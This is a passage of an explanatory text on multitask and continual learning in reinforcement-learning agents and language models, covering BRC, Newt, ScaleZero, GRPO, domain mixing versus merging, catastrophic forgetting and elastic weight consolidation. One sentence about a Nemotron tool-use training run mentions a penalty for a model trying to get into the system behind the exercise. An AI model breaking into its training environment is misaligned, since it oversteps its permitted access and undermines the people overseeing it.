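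BRC also measures forecast errors differently. The usual loss is the square of the error. If total rewards run to 1,000 in one task and to 1 in another, a 10% error in the first pushes on the network's output 1,000 times as hard as a 10% error in the second. BRC divides each task's rewards by roughly the largest total the agent has obtained in that task so far. It then splits the range of possible totals into intervals, and the network learns to give each interval a probability. The loss, cross-entropy, has the same form as the move-probability term in AlphaZero's formula and depends much less on the scale of the rewards.

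Along with its observations, the network receives a label that identifies the current task. This label, called a task embedding, is made of 32 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers as well as the network's weights, and tasks for similar bodies end up with similar labels. Using these labels worked better than giving each task its own output layer.

To measure how much each choice contributed, the researchers tried every combination of the three on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Removing any one of them lowered the score. Averaged over all the combinations, network size accounted for 62% of the improvement. The share of conflicting gradients also fell as the networks grew. Networks that learned a single task stopped improving at about 64 million weights, while the joint network was still improving beyond 250 million. Someone comparing the two approaches with small networks could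 therefore conclude that joint training was worse, when the joint network was only too small.

The full study used one set of training settings for 283 tasks, including tasks with walking robots, robot arms, robot hands and Atari games. The researchers divided the tasks among several joint training runs, so no single network learned all 283. In the largest run, one network learned to handle objects of 85 shapes with a robot hand.

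The clearest comparison with separate training used 20 difficult tasks for a humanoid with jointed hands. The network trained on all 20 together matched the best single-task agents after about half as much practice on each task and with 40 times fewer weight updates. Some of the single-task agents also used BRC, so the advantage did not come only from a better algorithm.

How impressive this is depends on whether one counts experience in total or per network. If each of the 20 separate agents needed two hours of practice, they would need 40 hours in total. The joint network would need one hour per task, or 20 in total, so it would learn the whole set of skills with half the experience. But the joint network learned from all 20 hours and each separate network from only two, so the experiment doesn't show that a joint network would do better if every separate network could have 20 hours on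 its one task. The number of updates also exaggerates the saving in computing, because each joint update used a batch of examples four times as large.

The researchers also trained networks on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared them on the three that all the networks had practised. Networks trained on more tasks scored higher on those three, especially the largest networks. Skills also carried over to new objects. After training on 85 shapes, the hand succeeded in over 90% of attempts on 29 unfamiliar ones. To get this result, the researchers used 300 steps of experience to choose the best existing label for each new shape, without changing the network's weights.

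Nauman and colleagues say that their results don't explain when tasks help one another. Tasks for the same body usually helped one another. When a set included different bodies, joint training helped only sometimes. When it didn't help, the network still learned, though slightly more slowly, whereas earlier methods had often failed altogether.

### Two hundred tasks in one run

In 2025, Hansen and colleagues went further by training a single agent, Newt, on 200 tasks by trial and error in one run. The tasks came from ten collections and included running on four legs, picking up a banana and playing 27 Atari games. For each task, a short written instruction describes the body Newt controls and what it should do, such as pushing a ball to a goal.

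Newt contains a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action and what reward will follow. Before acting, the agent uses this model to try out possible sequences of actions and chooses a promising one. The whole agent has only 20 million weights. It was trained for 100 million steps, an average of half a million per task, which would take about 11 days on one high-end consumer graphics card.

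Newt scored higher overall than two other agents that learned the 200 tasks jointly without a world model. Its average normalised score was 0.438, compared with 0.371 without the written instructions. In three of the ten collections, including Atari, Newt often did about as well as a simple network that only imitated demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks in these collections differ too much from one another, since many Atari games share little except joystick controls.

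Newt's results are weaker evidence than BRC's on the second reading. The main comparisons are with other joint learners and with imitators, so they don't show how close Newt came to 200 agents that each learned one task. Such agents did exist, and they produced the 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task that Newt trained on. Each had practised for 5 million steps, for a total of a billion, ten times Newt's own practice. Because it uses these demonstrations, Newt's method is partly a return to copying experts. Newt could also learn without them, but it did less well.

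Newt's training helped it learn new tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained it further on each of 20 new tasks or bodies. After 100,000 steps, it averaged 0.868, while an agent that started from random weights averaged 0.480. Newt was less good at following instructions. It succeeded in 0.3% of attempts when told to push an unfamiliar object, but in 21% when the instruction wrongly called the object a cube, a word from its training.

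In June 2026, an agent called MR.Q, which does no planning, beat Newt on Newt's own tasks (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Like Newt, MR.Q learns to predict what will happen after an action. But it uses the predictions only during training, as an extra source of error signals that improve its internal description of each situation. With 10 million steps of practice, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten collections when the agents learned each collection separately, and it needed less computing time.

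The lead was smaller when each agent learned all 200 tasks together. MR.Q learned faster at first, scoring 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but by the end of training they were about level. MR.Q was also somewhat better at 28 new tasks, averaging 0.62 to Newt's 0.55 after 200,000 steps of extra practice on each.

### Games with little in common

Atari games are a harder test of joint training than a set of robot tasks, because each game has its own pictures, rules and goals. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) first trained UniZero, an agent that plans with a world model, on eight games together. It soon mastered Pong, but in harder games such as Seaquest its score rose for a while and then collapsed. At the same time, many units in the network stopped responding to any input, and the numbers in its internal description of the game grew out of control.

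The researchers call this plasticity collapse, meaning that the network loses its ability to learn anything new. In their view, large gradients from easy games overwhelm those from hard games, and the shared layers can no longer represent all the games well. They tried several cures, and the best was a mixture of experts. In this design each layer contains many small sub-networks, known as experts, and a selector sends each input to a few of them. Two games that use different experts don't disturb each other's weights there. If one game uses a experts, another uses b and they share U, the researchers estimate that conflict in the layer is at most about

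G × U / (a × b)

where G is the greatest conflict within any one expert. If each game uses two experts and they have one in common, the limit is a quarter of G.

The resulting agent, ScaleZero, learned 26 Atari games in one run, with little play in each, and 18 robot tasks in another. The table compares it with UniZero networks that each learned one task. The Atari scores use the same scale as Agent57's, with the human reference player at 100%. The robot tasks are scored out of 1,000.

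| Test | Separate UniZero networks | One UniZero network | One ScaleZero network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| 26 Atari games, median | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| 18 robot tasks, mean | 787 | not given | 770 |
| 18 robot tasks, median | 875 | not given | 887 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that ScaleZero performs on a par with specialised agents. The mean scores support this, but on Atari its median score is lower than that of the separate networks and no better than that of the original joint network. Large gains in some games raised the mean, while performance on the typical game was still worse than with separate networks. The comparison also changes both the training method and the network design, since the joint agent uses the new design and the separate agents use the old one. Separate ScaleZero networks might have done better than separate UniZero networks,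 in which case joint training would still lower performance, but the table would not show it.

Another version of ScaleZero stops practising each task once it is solved. It then freezes the existing weights and adds small sets of new ones for the remaining tasks. On the robot tasks, it matched the separate agents with 28.5% less practice than ordinary ScaleZero needed. Giving every task equal practice is therefore wasteful when some tasks are much easier than others.

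### Disagreement about the cause

The researchers agree that tasks can interfere with each other, but they recommend very different solutions. Nauman and colleagues think the network should be larger and the loss less sensitive to the scale of rewards. Pu and colleagues think the network should be divided so that different tasks can use different parts. Both solutions reduce conflict between gradients, so measuring that conflict does not show which group is right. The conflict may be partly a symptom of too little capacity in the network.

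Their findings conflict on some points. Task labels were one of BRC's three ingredients, but in Pu and colleagues' tests they only sped up learning of the easier games and did not prevent the collapse. In the same tests, a method for correcting gradients gave inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower. Nauman and colleagues reported that joint training without a mixture of experts did at least as well as separate training on each of their test sets, including one of 26 Atari games. The difference may come from the agents. UniZero has to learn a model of every game and plan with it, while BRC only has to predict rewards, so sharing one network may be harder in UniZero.

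Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, argue almost the reverse, that a world model makes joint training efficient. One task may require a robot to turn left where another requires it to turn right, but turning left has the same physical effect in both, so the model's correct prediction is the same. Suppose a robot needs P hours of experience to learn the physics of its body and R hours to learn what one task rewards. For K tasks, a robot with a shared model needs about P + K × R hours, while one that learns each task from the beginning needs K × (P + R). If P were 100 and R were 1, 20 tasks would take 120 hours with a shared model and 2,020 without one.

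This calculation assumes that agents without a world model share nothing useful between tasks. That is too strong an assumption, because BRC has no world model and still learned humanoid tasks with half the practice. But Liu and colleagues also support their approach with experiments. Their agent, EZ-M, with 16 million weights, outscored a billion-weight version of BRC on a set of humanoid tasks when both were limited to a million steps. Its scores also rose as the number of tasks trained together increased from one to four to nine. Joint training can therefore work without a very large network. EZ-M did worse than BRC at a difficult sitting task, perhaps because contact between parts of the robot's own body is hard to predict.

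Obando-Ceron and colleagues take a position between these two. They think that learning to predict the consequences of actions is valuable mainly because it gives the network a better internal description of the world, and that planning adds little. They also tested TD3, a simpler agent that does not learn to predict consequences. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of four collections of tasks, which supports their view. But TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four, which makes their view less convincing, because MR.Q's better descriptions can't fully explain why it beat Newt. Newt may simply have learned slowly over the first 10 million steps.

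The explanation that fits most of the results is that joint training helps when tasks have a lot in common and the network can handle their differences separately. Twenty tasks for one humanoid share a body, gravity and many movements. Pong and Seaquest have almost nothing in common, so one network can at best learn both as well as separate networks would. A person who takes up the piano and Spanish in the same year is closer to the Pong and Seaquest case.

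### How the tests differ from a person's experience

Even where joint training matches separate training, the agents learn under conditions that people rarely have. The experimenters choose the tasks in advance, keep all of them available until the end, and tell the network which task it is doing through a label or a written instruction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes these assumptions explicit in a general description of the problem, in which the agent receives its task from outside, keeps the same task throughout each attempt, and has one fixed body. A child at a birthday party isn't given a label for each task and has to work out whether to share, run or sit still.

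Labels don't always give AI an unfair advantage over people, who also need a cue to learn two opposing force fields. AI and people differ more in how they get their experience. BRC practises all its tasks at once, in many copies of a simulator, and a simulated humanoid that falls can restart immediately. The agents also store their past experience and keep training on it. Liu and colleagues found that, of the features they removed from EZ-M, the most important was a separate store for each task, which kept easy tasks from crowding out hard ones.

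Because old and new experience are always mixed together, a network has little opportunity to forget a task. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether it could add a skill later. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) studies that problem by adding ten tasks to agents already trained on 70. The joint-training experiments also don't show that a network can learn many tasks from as little experience as a person needs, though some agents can learn single games in about the playing time a human gets.

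A person has one body and one stream of experience, so time spent practicing the piano can't be spent learning Spanish. BRC's 20 humanoid tasks took up to 2 million steps of practice each, or up to 40 million in total, which a single robot would have had to carry out one after another. Zhu notes that real robots also can't easily restart after every mistake. But people have an easier problem in one respect, because they use the same body for every skill, while Newt had to control dozens of different bodies, from a four-legged walker to a space rocket.

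## How language models come to have many skills

The agents in the joint-training experiments learned at most 200 tasks in one run, and the experimenters chose and labelled every task. A language model learns far more skills at once, and nobody lists them in advance. It picks up most of them in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code.

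### Predicting text as joint training

The loss for a passage is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the word in position t and p is the probability the network gave that word after seeing the earlier ones. A word to which the network gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6.

Different passages require different skills. The network has to translate to predict the word after "the Spanish for dog is", add to predict the total at the foot of a bill, and know some chess to predict the next move in a published game. If the text is sorted by skill, the total loss is a sum, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each L is the loss on one skill and each w is that skill's share of the text. Minimizing this sum is joint training on an enormous number of tasks.

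Learning to predict text is easier than joint training on games in two ways. The loss measures every skill in the same unit, so no skill dominates because of how somebody chose to score it, although common skills still outweigh rare ones. The text is also fixed, so a network that is bad at Spanish doesn't collect worse Spanish data. But it is harder in another way, because there are no task labels and the network has to work out what to do from the passage itself. OpenAI's researchers made this argument in 2019 when they presented GPT-2, an early language model. They found that if they added "TL;DR:", which web users often write before a summary, to the end of an article, GPT-2 would try to summarise it, although nobody had trained it to do so. Its summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

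Pretraining refutes the first reading, since one set of weights holds all these skills. It is weaker evidence against the second, because developers don't normally train a separate network for each skill as a comparison. Languages are a partial exception. In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained networks of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 improved performance on languages with little text, but adding many more lowered performance. Using larger networks recovered some of the loss, as it did with simulated robots.

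### Copying and practice

Pretraining text is a product of human learning. The players in a published chess game may have practised for years to find their moves, and a model that learns to predict those moves copies the result without the practice. On this view, language models show that one network can hold many skills, as Gato did, but not that it can learn them from its own experience.

The reply is that developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. In the most common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Each answer then gets an advantage,

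A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own mark and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution.

But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that a model must therefore already have some chance of finding the solution, and that developers buy large numbers of expert demonstrations to give it that chance. This practice starts from ability the model gained by copying, whereas AlphaZero started from random moves.

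*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives an idea of how much each part contributes. It tested a small pretrained model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The pretrained model solved 5.7% of them on average. After imitating 14 million example answers on many subjects, it solved 51.3%, and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 70.4%. Imitation therefore accounted for most of the gain. Without imitation, the model could also barely write a well-formed program, so reinforcement learning on coding could hardly begin.

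Practice can nevertheless improve a model where imitation doesn't. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same pretrained Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics examples in two ways. The model scored 71.6% on a standard mathematics test before this training, 65.8% after imitating worked solutions, and 79.8% after reinforcement learning instead. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. It also improved on four general mathematics tests, and that improvement came with the reinforcement stage.

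### Three ways to combine domains

After pretraining, a developer who wants a model to improve at mathematics, coding and conversation has three main options: train it on a mix of all three, train it on one after another, or train a specialist model in each and merge the specialists.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has moved towards training its models on many kinds of task at once. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), this was more stable and gave better overall results than the company's earlier training in stages, which often damaged some abilities. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that mixing tasks helps prevent a model from getting worse at individual ones during training. NVIDIA still trained that model on long software-engineering jobs in a separate stage, because they take so long that they would hold up everything else. A later model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), had one joint stage that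 covered software engineering, office work, web search, mathematics, safety and conversation.

Other developers merge specialist models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses merging because mixed training has to reconcile competing changes to the weights, and because the result of training in sequence may depend on the order. The simplest way to merge is to combine the specialists' weights arithmetically. Another way is a form of distillation in which a student model writes its own answers, the specialist in the relevant subject gives its probabilities for the next word at every point, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a merger of twelve specialists, explains that a student that only copied good, finished answers would get no guidance on what to do after making a mistake of its own.

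Merging can preserve most of what the specialists learned. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student that learned from six specialists in tasks involving text and images recovered 97.0% of their average improvement, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. But like copying expert agents, merging doesn't test the second reading. Some developers combine the methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint stage intended partly to give specialists a good starting point.

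### When every answer can be checked

*To Mix or To Merge* compares mixing and merging directly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of their model for 400 steps each, one each on mathematics, coding, science, following precise instructions and using software tools. They also trained another copy on all five subjects mixed together for 1,000 steps. A program could check the answers in every subject.

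The mixed model averaged 61.2 over nine tests, while the best merged model averaged 61.6 but needed more computing time. The mixed model used 58.3% as much. When each specialist was trained for 200 steps, so that the two approaches had about the same amount of practice, merging gave an average of 57.0.

The comparison between the mixed model and the specialist in each subject is the more important one for the second reading. The mixed model did better on six of the nine tests, worse by about two points on both coding tests, and very slightly worse on one science test. It also trained less on each subject than the specialist did. For example, about a quarter of its training questions were in mathematics, the equivalent of some 250 steps, compared with the mathematics specialist's 400.

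The researchers also compared these two models problem by problem on the 2025 AIME, with 64 attempts at each problem. They report that the mixed model did better on 16 of the 30 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three, but their printed scores show 12 better, nine worse and nine tied. Many of the differences are too small to mean anything. Four problems account for most of the improvement, and on the other 26 together the mixed model was slightly behind. On one of the four, it succeeded in 55% of attempts and the specialist in 5%. The mixed model's higher average, 73.4% against 70.4%, is therefore good evidence that the other subjects did little harm to mathematics, but weaker evidence that they helped.

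The mixed model was poor at judging its own reasoning, an ability these scores don't measure. The researchers showed each model the reasoning from its earlier answers, without the final answer, and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct one. The mixed model judged correctly 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% before reinforcement learning and over 80% for the merged models. Interference may therefore damage an ability that nobody was training or measuring.

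### Why imitation conflicts more than reinforcement

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* offers a reason the subjects interfered so little. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is training by imitation, and RL is reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in several ways on mathematics, science, logic and coding. The table shows the change in its average score on six tests, in percentage points.

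| Training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each subject | +5.5 | +9.3 |
| All subjects mixed | +5.2 | +8.9 |
| One subject after another | −8.3 | +10.2 |

Mixing the subjects during training lowered scores by less than half a point with either imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation failed when the model learned the subjects one after another, which left it worse than before training. It also failed when the researchers trained specialists separately and added up the changes to their weights. The combined model kept only about 65% of the specialists' performance, compared with 94% for reinforcement learning.

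In imitation, the gradient from each example pushes the weights in the direction that makes a given answer more likely, and the whole push counts. In GRPO, the advantages of a group of answers always add up to zero, so whatever the answers' directions have in common cancels out. Suppose a network with two weights writes one right and one wrong answer, with advantages of +1 and −1. Making the right answer more likely would change the weights by (5, 1), and making the wrong one more likely would change them by (5, −1). GRPO averages (5, 1) and −(5, −1), which gives (0, 1). The shared 5 cancels, and only the part where the answers differ remains. Imitating the right answer would change the weights by (5, 1).

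The researchers define interference, I, as the average dot product of two tasks' gradients, and prove that

|I| ≤ M₁ × M₂ for imitation

|I| ≤ V₁ × V₂ for reinforcement

where M is the typical size of the push from one example answer and V is the typical spread among the pushes from the model's own answers to a single question. V is small because the same model wrote all the answers. The researchers measured about 7 for M and 0.01 for V, which puts the limit at about 50 for imitation and 0.0001 for reinforcement.

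However, the bound proves less than it appears to. It limits how much one task can help another as well as how much it can harm it. Smaller steps also slow progress on the task itself, so the important quantity is the angle between the gradients, which the bound doesn't determine. The researchers did find that gradients for different tasks were much closer to perpendicular under reinforcement, with cosines of about 0.001 compared with 0.1 for imitation. But *To Mix or To Merge* found more overlap. Nearly half of the weights that at least one of two specialists had changed noticeably had been changed by both, compared with the 18% expected by chance, and their changes pointed in slightly similar directions. Subjects can apparently coexist even when they use many of the same weights.

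### Mathematics and conversation

Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent interference. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and open-ended chat. No program can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is right, so a second network trained on people's preferences, called a reward model, scored the chat answers. The chat score below is the average of three tests. One of them, AlpacaEval, measures the percentage of answers that a judging model rates above those of GPT-4, an older model.

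| Training | Mathematics | Chat | AlpacaEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 35.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 26.2 |
| Both mixed, with gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 59.3 |

A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points below the chat specialist at chat, whereas a model trained in the reverse order scored only about one point below the mathematics specialist at mathematics. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the model's answers are. Training on mathematics usually makes a model's next word more predictable, while training on chat makes it less predictable. A model that starts chat training after mathematics therefore produces a narrower range of answers, and reinforcement learning can only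 reward answers that the model produces.

They recommend training on chat first, but their results support this only weakly. Chat performance suffered in both orders, dropping 6.9 points when mathematics came second. On a Llama model from Meta, the chat score ended at −0.1 when chat came first, compared with 31.0 in the opposite order. Order can matter even more with a third subject. The Qwen model's mathematics score fell to 0.9 when it learned mathematics, then chat, then instruction-following, but was 59.9 when it learned chat before mathematics.

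The gradient surgery in the last row of the table applies PCGrad separately to each part of the network, so that a conflict in one part doesn't alter the changes to the others. With it, a single Qwen network came close to the mathematics specialist and beat the chat specialist. Much of the interference came from the training method, as it did with the robot arms. Surgery was not always necessary, though. When the researchers added instruction-following as a third subject, ordinary mixing brought the Qwen model's chat score to 49.3, slightly above the 48.2 it reached with surgery.

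Cai and colleagues found much more interference than *To Mix or To Merge* did, probably in part because the tasks were different. *To Mix or To Merge* used only subjects with checkable answers, which all depend on careful reasoning. Cai and colleagues also included chat, where tone, style and judgement matter too. But the experiments differed in other ways, including their starting models. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had already been trained to imitate millions of chat answers before reinforcement learning began, while Cai and colleagues started from pretrained models.

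Yin and colleagues helped to separate these influences by varying the questions and the type of reward independently. Mathematics scores rose by similar amounts whether the model practised on mathematics or chat, and whether a checker or a reward model marked its answers. A model that practised only on chat, and never saw a correct answer, scored 79.2% on the mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for a model that practised on mathematics. Mathematics practice did much less for chat. With a checker, it brought the AlpacaEval score to 29.9, compared with 61.2 for chat practice. This fits the asymmetry that Cai and colleagues found.

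Their results also suggest that learning other skills lowers scores on some chat tests but not others. When the model learned mathematics before chat, its final AlpacaEval score was 48.8, compared with 61.2 for chat alone, but its score on a second chat test, Arena-Hard, was 80.3, compared with 79.4. In Cai and colleagues' mixed run, too, nearly all the drop in chat scores was on AlpacaEval. The model matched or beat the chat specialist on one of the other two tests and was a point behind on the other.

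Less practice explains some of the rest. Yin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 questions, half mathematics and half chat, using a checker for the mathematics and a reward model for the chat. Its AlpacaEval score was 46.5, well below 61.2. But a model trained on about 3,000 questions, all of them chat, scored 46.4. When a reward model scored both subjects, the mixed model reached 54.0. In this experiment, adding mathematics reduced the amount of chat training but did no further harm to chat.

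### Purpose-made data for each skill

Even if one network can learn many subjects together, its breadth may come mostly from the effort people put into each subject. Patel argues that every skill a developer adds needs at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. If he is right, a language model has many skills because developers have supplied data for many skills, not because learning some makes it good at learning others.

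*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five separate training runs, for software engineering, constraints, tool use, charts and documents. In the tool-use run, the reward depended on the share of required criteria that the model met, with deductions for prohibited content and unrequested side effects. The model received a reward of −0.25 if it tried to get into the system behind the exercise. People had to design those criteria and prohibitions before the model could practise.

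Patel also says that GRPO has a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The published experiments used fewer attempts. The mathematics specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* made about 37 per problem, and Yin and colleagues' models made about 12 per question. Even so, that specialist made about 820,000 attempts at mathematics problems in total, after imitating 14 million examples on many subjects.

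Training a language model on one skill can improve others. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six subjects at a time, using 1,000 questions per subject. Training on questions about tables raised scores by 14.6 percentage points on simulation, where the model has to work out what a program will do. Training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Training on all six subjects together gave better results in every subject than training on any single one, even the subject being tested. However, the mixture contained 6,000 questions rather than 1,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more practice.

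Yang and colleagues then used the angles between gradients to choose subjects that were likely to help the others. One model's average score was 33.9% with this method, compared with 31.8% when subjects were mixed at random. Mathematics was among the least helpful subjects, perhaps because the model had already seen a lot of it in pretraining. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that practice on mathematics questions raised a programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%, though almost none of the questions involved programming.

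Such large gains from so little practice probably come from skills the model had partly learned in pretraining. Yin and colleagues' model got most of its improvement in mathematics from about 1,000 chat questions, which can't have taught it much mathematics. If practice on one subject mainly makes existing knowledge of another easier to use, these results fit Patel's view that wide data supplied the knowledge.

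Transfer is weaker when a new skill requires an unfamiliar kind of action. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on mathematics, coding, science or instruction-following alone did not improve the use of software tools. When training also included tool use, the other subjects helped, and the mixed model scored 60.7, compared with 59.1 for a model trained only on tool use.

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it separated knowledge of a task from familiarity with the interface, the software through which a model acts. On a test that required several function calls in a row, a model that had imitated successful solutions through other interfaces succeeded 8.5% of the time. A model that had only rehearsed with the test's interface succeeded 32.5% of the time, and one that had done both succeeded 58.8% of the time. A program generated the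 rehearsal exercises, which told the model exactly which operations to carry out. A model can therefore get at least some of the practice a new skill requires without a human expert writing each example.

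## Adding new skills without losing old ones

Developers give a language model nearly all its skills before release, using data gathered in advance. Several methods have added skills to a trained network with little or no loss of the old ones, so the third reading of the claim, that no network can add a skill without losing old ones, is false as an absolute statement. But these methods work only under certain conditions, such as keeping examples of the old tasks, and a method that suits one kind of new learning often does badly at another.

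### How a network forgets

Suppose a network has learned chess and its developer now trains it only on Go. The weights it uses for chess also take part in many other calculations. The loss now measures only mistakes at Go, and gradient descent shifts each weight in whatever direction reduces them. If a shift also ruins a calculation needed for chess, the loss doesn't rise, so no later step repairs the damage. After thousands of steps, the network may play Go well but chess very badly.

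This catastrophic forgetting can happen even when the network has enough capacity to play both games. Many settings of the weights may let it play both well, but nothing in the Go training steers it towards one of them. When two tasks' gradients conflict, a step that improves the new task makes the old one worse. In joint training, the old task's gradient counteracts this at every step, but when the network trains on the new task alone, nothing does, and its performance on the old task keeps falling.

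### Mixing in old data

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes saved examples from the old tasks into training on the new one. As Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, this prevents forgetting because the weights must suit all the tasks together. In effect, it turns sequential training back into joint training. The brain may do something similar when the hippocampus replays memories to the cortex.

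But the store of old examples grows with the number of tasks, and so does the work of adding each new one. If training on each task takes a day and the developer repeats all the earlier ones whenever a new one arrives, ten tasks take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days instead of ten, and 100 tasks take 5,050 days.

Mixing a sample of a language model's old training data into the new material, a method called replay, can be enough to preserve what the model already learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, goes too far in saying that developers have to retrain the model on all the old data as well as the new. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues trained a language model on English text and then on German, with English making up a quarter of the second stage. It did about as well as a model trained from the beginning on all the text. When the second stage was also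 in English, 5% old text was enough. Replay does require access to the old data, though, and a company adapting somebody else's model often doesn't have it.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity and become unable to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old tasks. Loss of plasticity stopped Pu and colleagues' joint agent from improving at the harder Atari games.

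In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues separated this problem from forgetting by testing a network only on its newest task, so forgetting old tasks could not directly lower its scores. The network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy was about 89% on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a simple linear model.

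One cause is that some units in the network stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights change so much that the total is negative for every picture, a slight change in those weights doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent stops updating them and the unit keeps outputting zero. As more units get stuck this way, less of the network can learn.

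Dohare, Sutton and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, named after backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. From time to time it resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units, giving them random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't disturb the network's output before they have learned anything. A network trained this way kept learning new pairs well throughout the sequence.

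But this doesn't protect old skills. After long training on Go, the algorithm may reset a unit that matters only for chess because it seems useless. Methods that protect old skills risk making new ones harder to learn, because weights that are held fixed can't adapt to them.

### Elastic weight consolidation

In December 2016, two months after Hadsell complained about Atari games, she, Kirkpatrick and other DeepMind researchers presented a partial answer called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which a scientific journal published in 2017. They took the idea from research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its nerve cells grow larger and stronger, and stay that way for months. If experimenters erase only the enlarged parts, the mouse loses the skill.

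EWC likewise makes a weight harder to move the more it matters to an old task. After task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is one of the weights and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, an estimate of how sharply the loss on task A rises as that weight moves away. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

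A network with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose the old task is best served when the weight is 0 and has an importance of 4, so its loss is ½ × 4 × θ². The new task is best served at 1 and has an importance of 1, so its loss is ½ × (θ − 1)². Ordinary training on the new task moves the weight to 1, which raises the old task's loss from 0 to 2. With λ = 1, EWC instead minimises

½(θ − 1)² + ½ × 4 × θ²

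The slope of this sum is (θ − 1) + 4θ, which is zero at θ = 0.2, where the old task's loss is only 0.08. Joint training on both tasks would minimise the same sum and also stop at 0.2. In this example, EWC matches joint training without any old data, storing only the weight's old value and its importance.

However, the loss on the new task has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.32, when it could have reached 0 if the weight had been trained on that task alone. No algorithm can make a single weight work well for both tasks. If the network had a second weight that didn't matter for the old task, training on the new task could change it freely. EWC depends on large networks having many such weights.

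The match with joint training is exact only because the old task's loss in the example is a parabola, which the penalty reproduces. In a real network, the loss's shape near the old solution poorly predicts the loss further away. EWC also penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can discourage a harmless change as much as a harmful one. Suppose the old task's loss is ½(a + b)², where a and b are two weights that both start at 0. Each has an importance of 1, so the penalty is ½(a² + b²). Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the loss at 0, but the penalty is 1. Raising both by 1 increases the loss to 2, but the penalty is still 1.

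Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this kind of error. They trained an agent on one game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that should have had no effect, according to the importance estimates, still lowered the score. They concluded that EWC had underestimated the importance of some weights.

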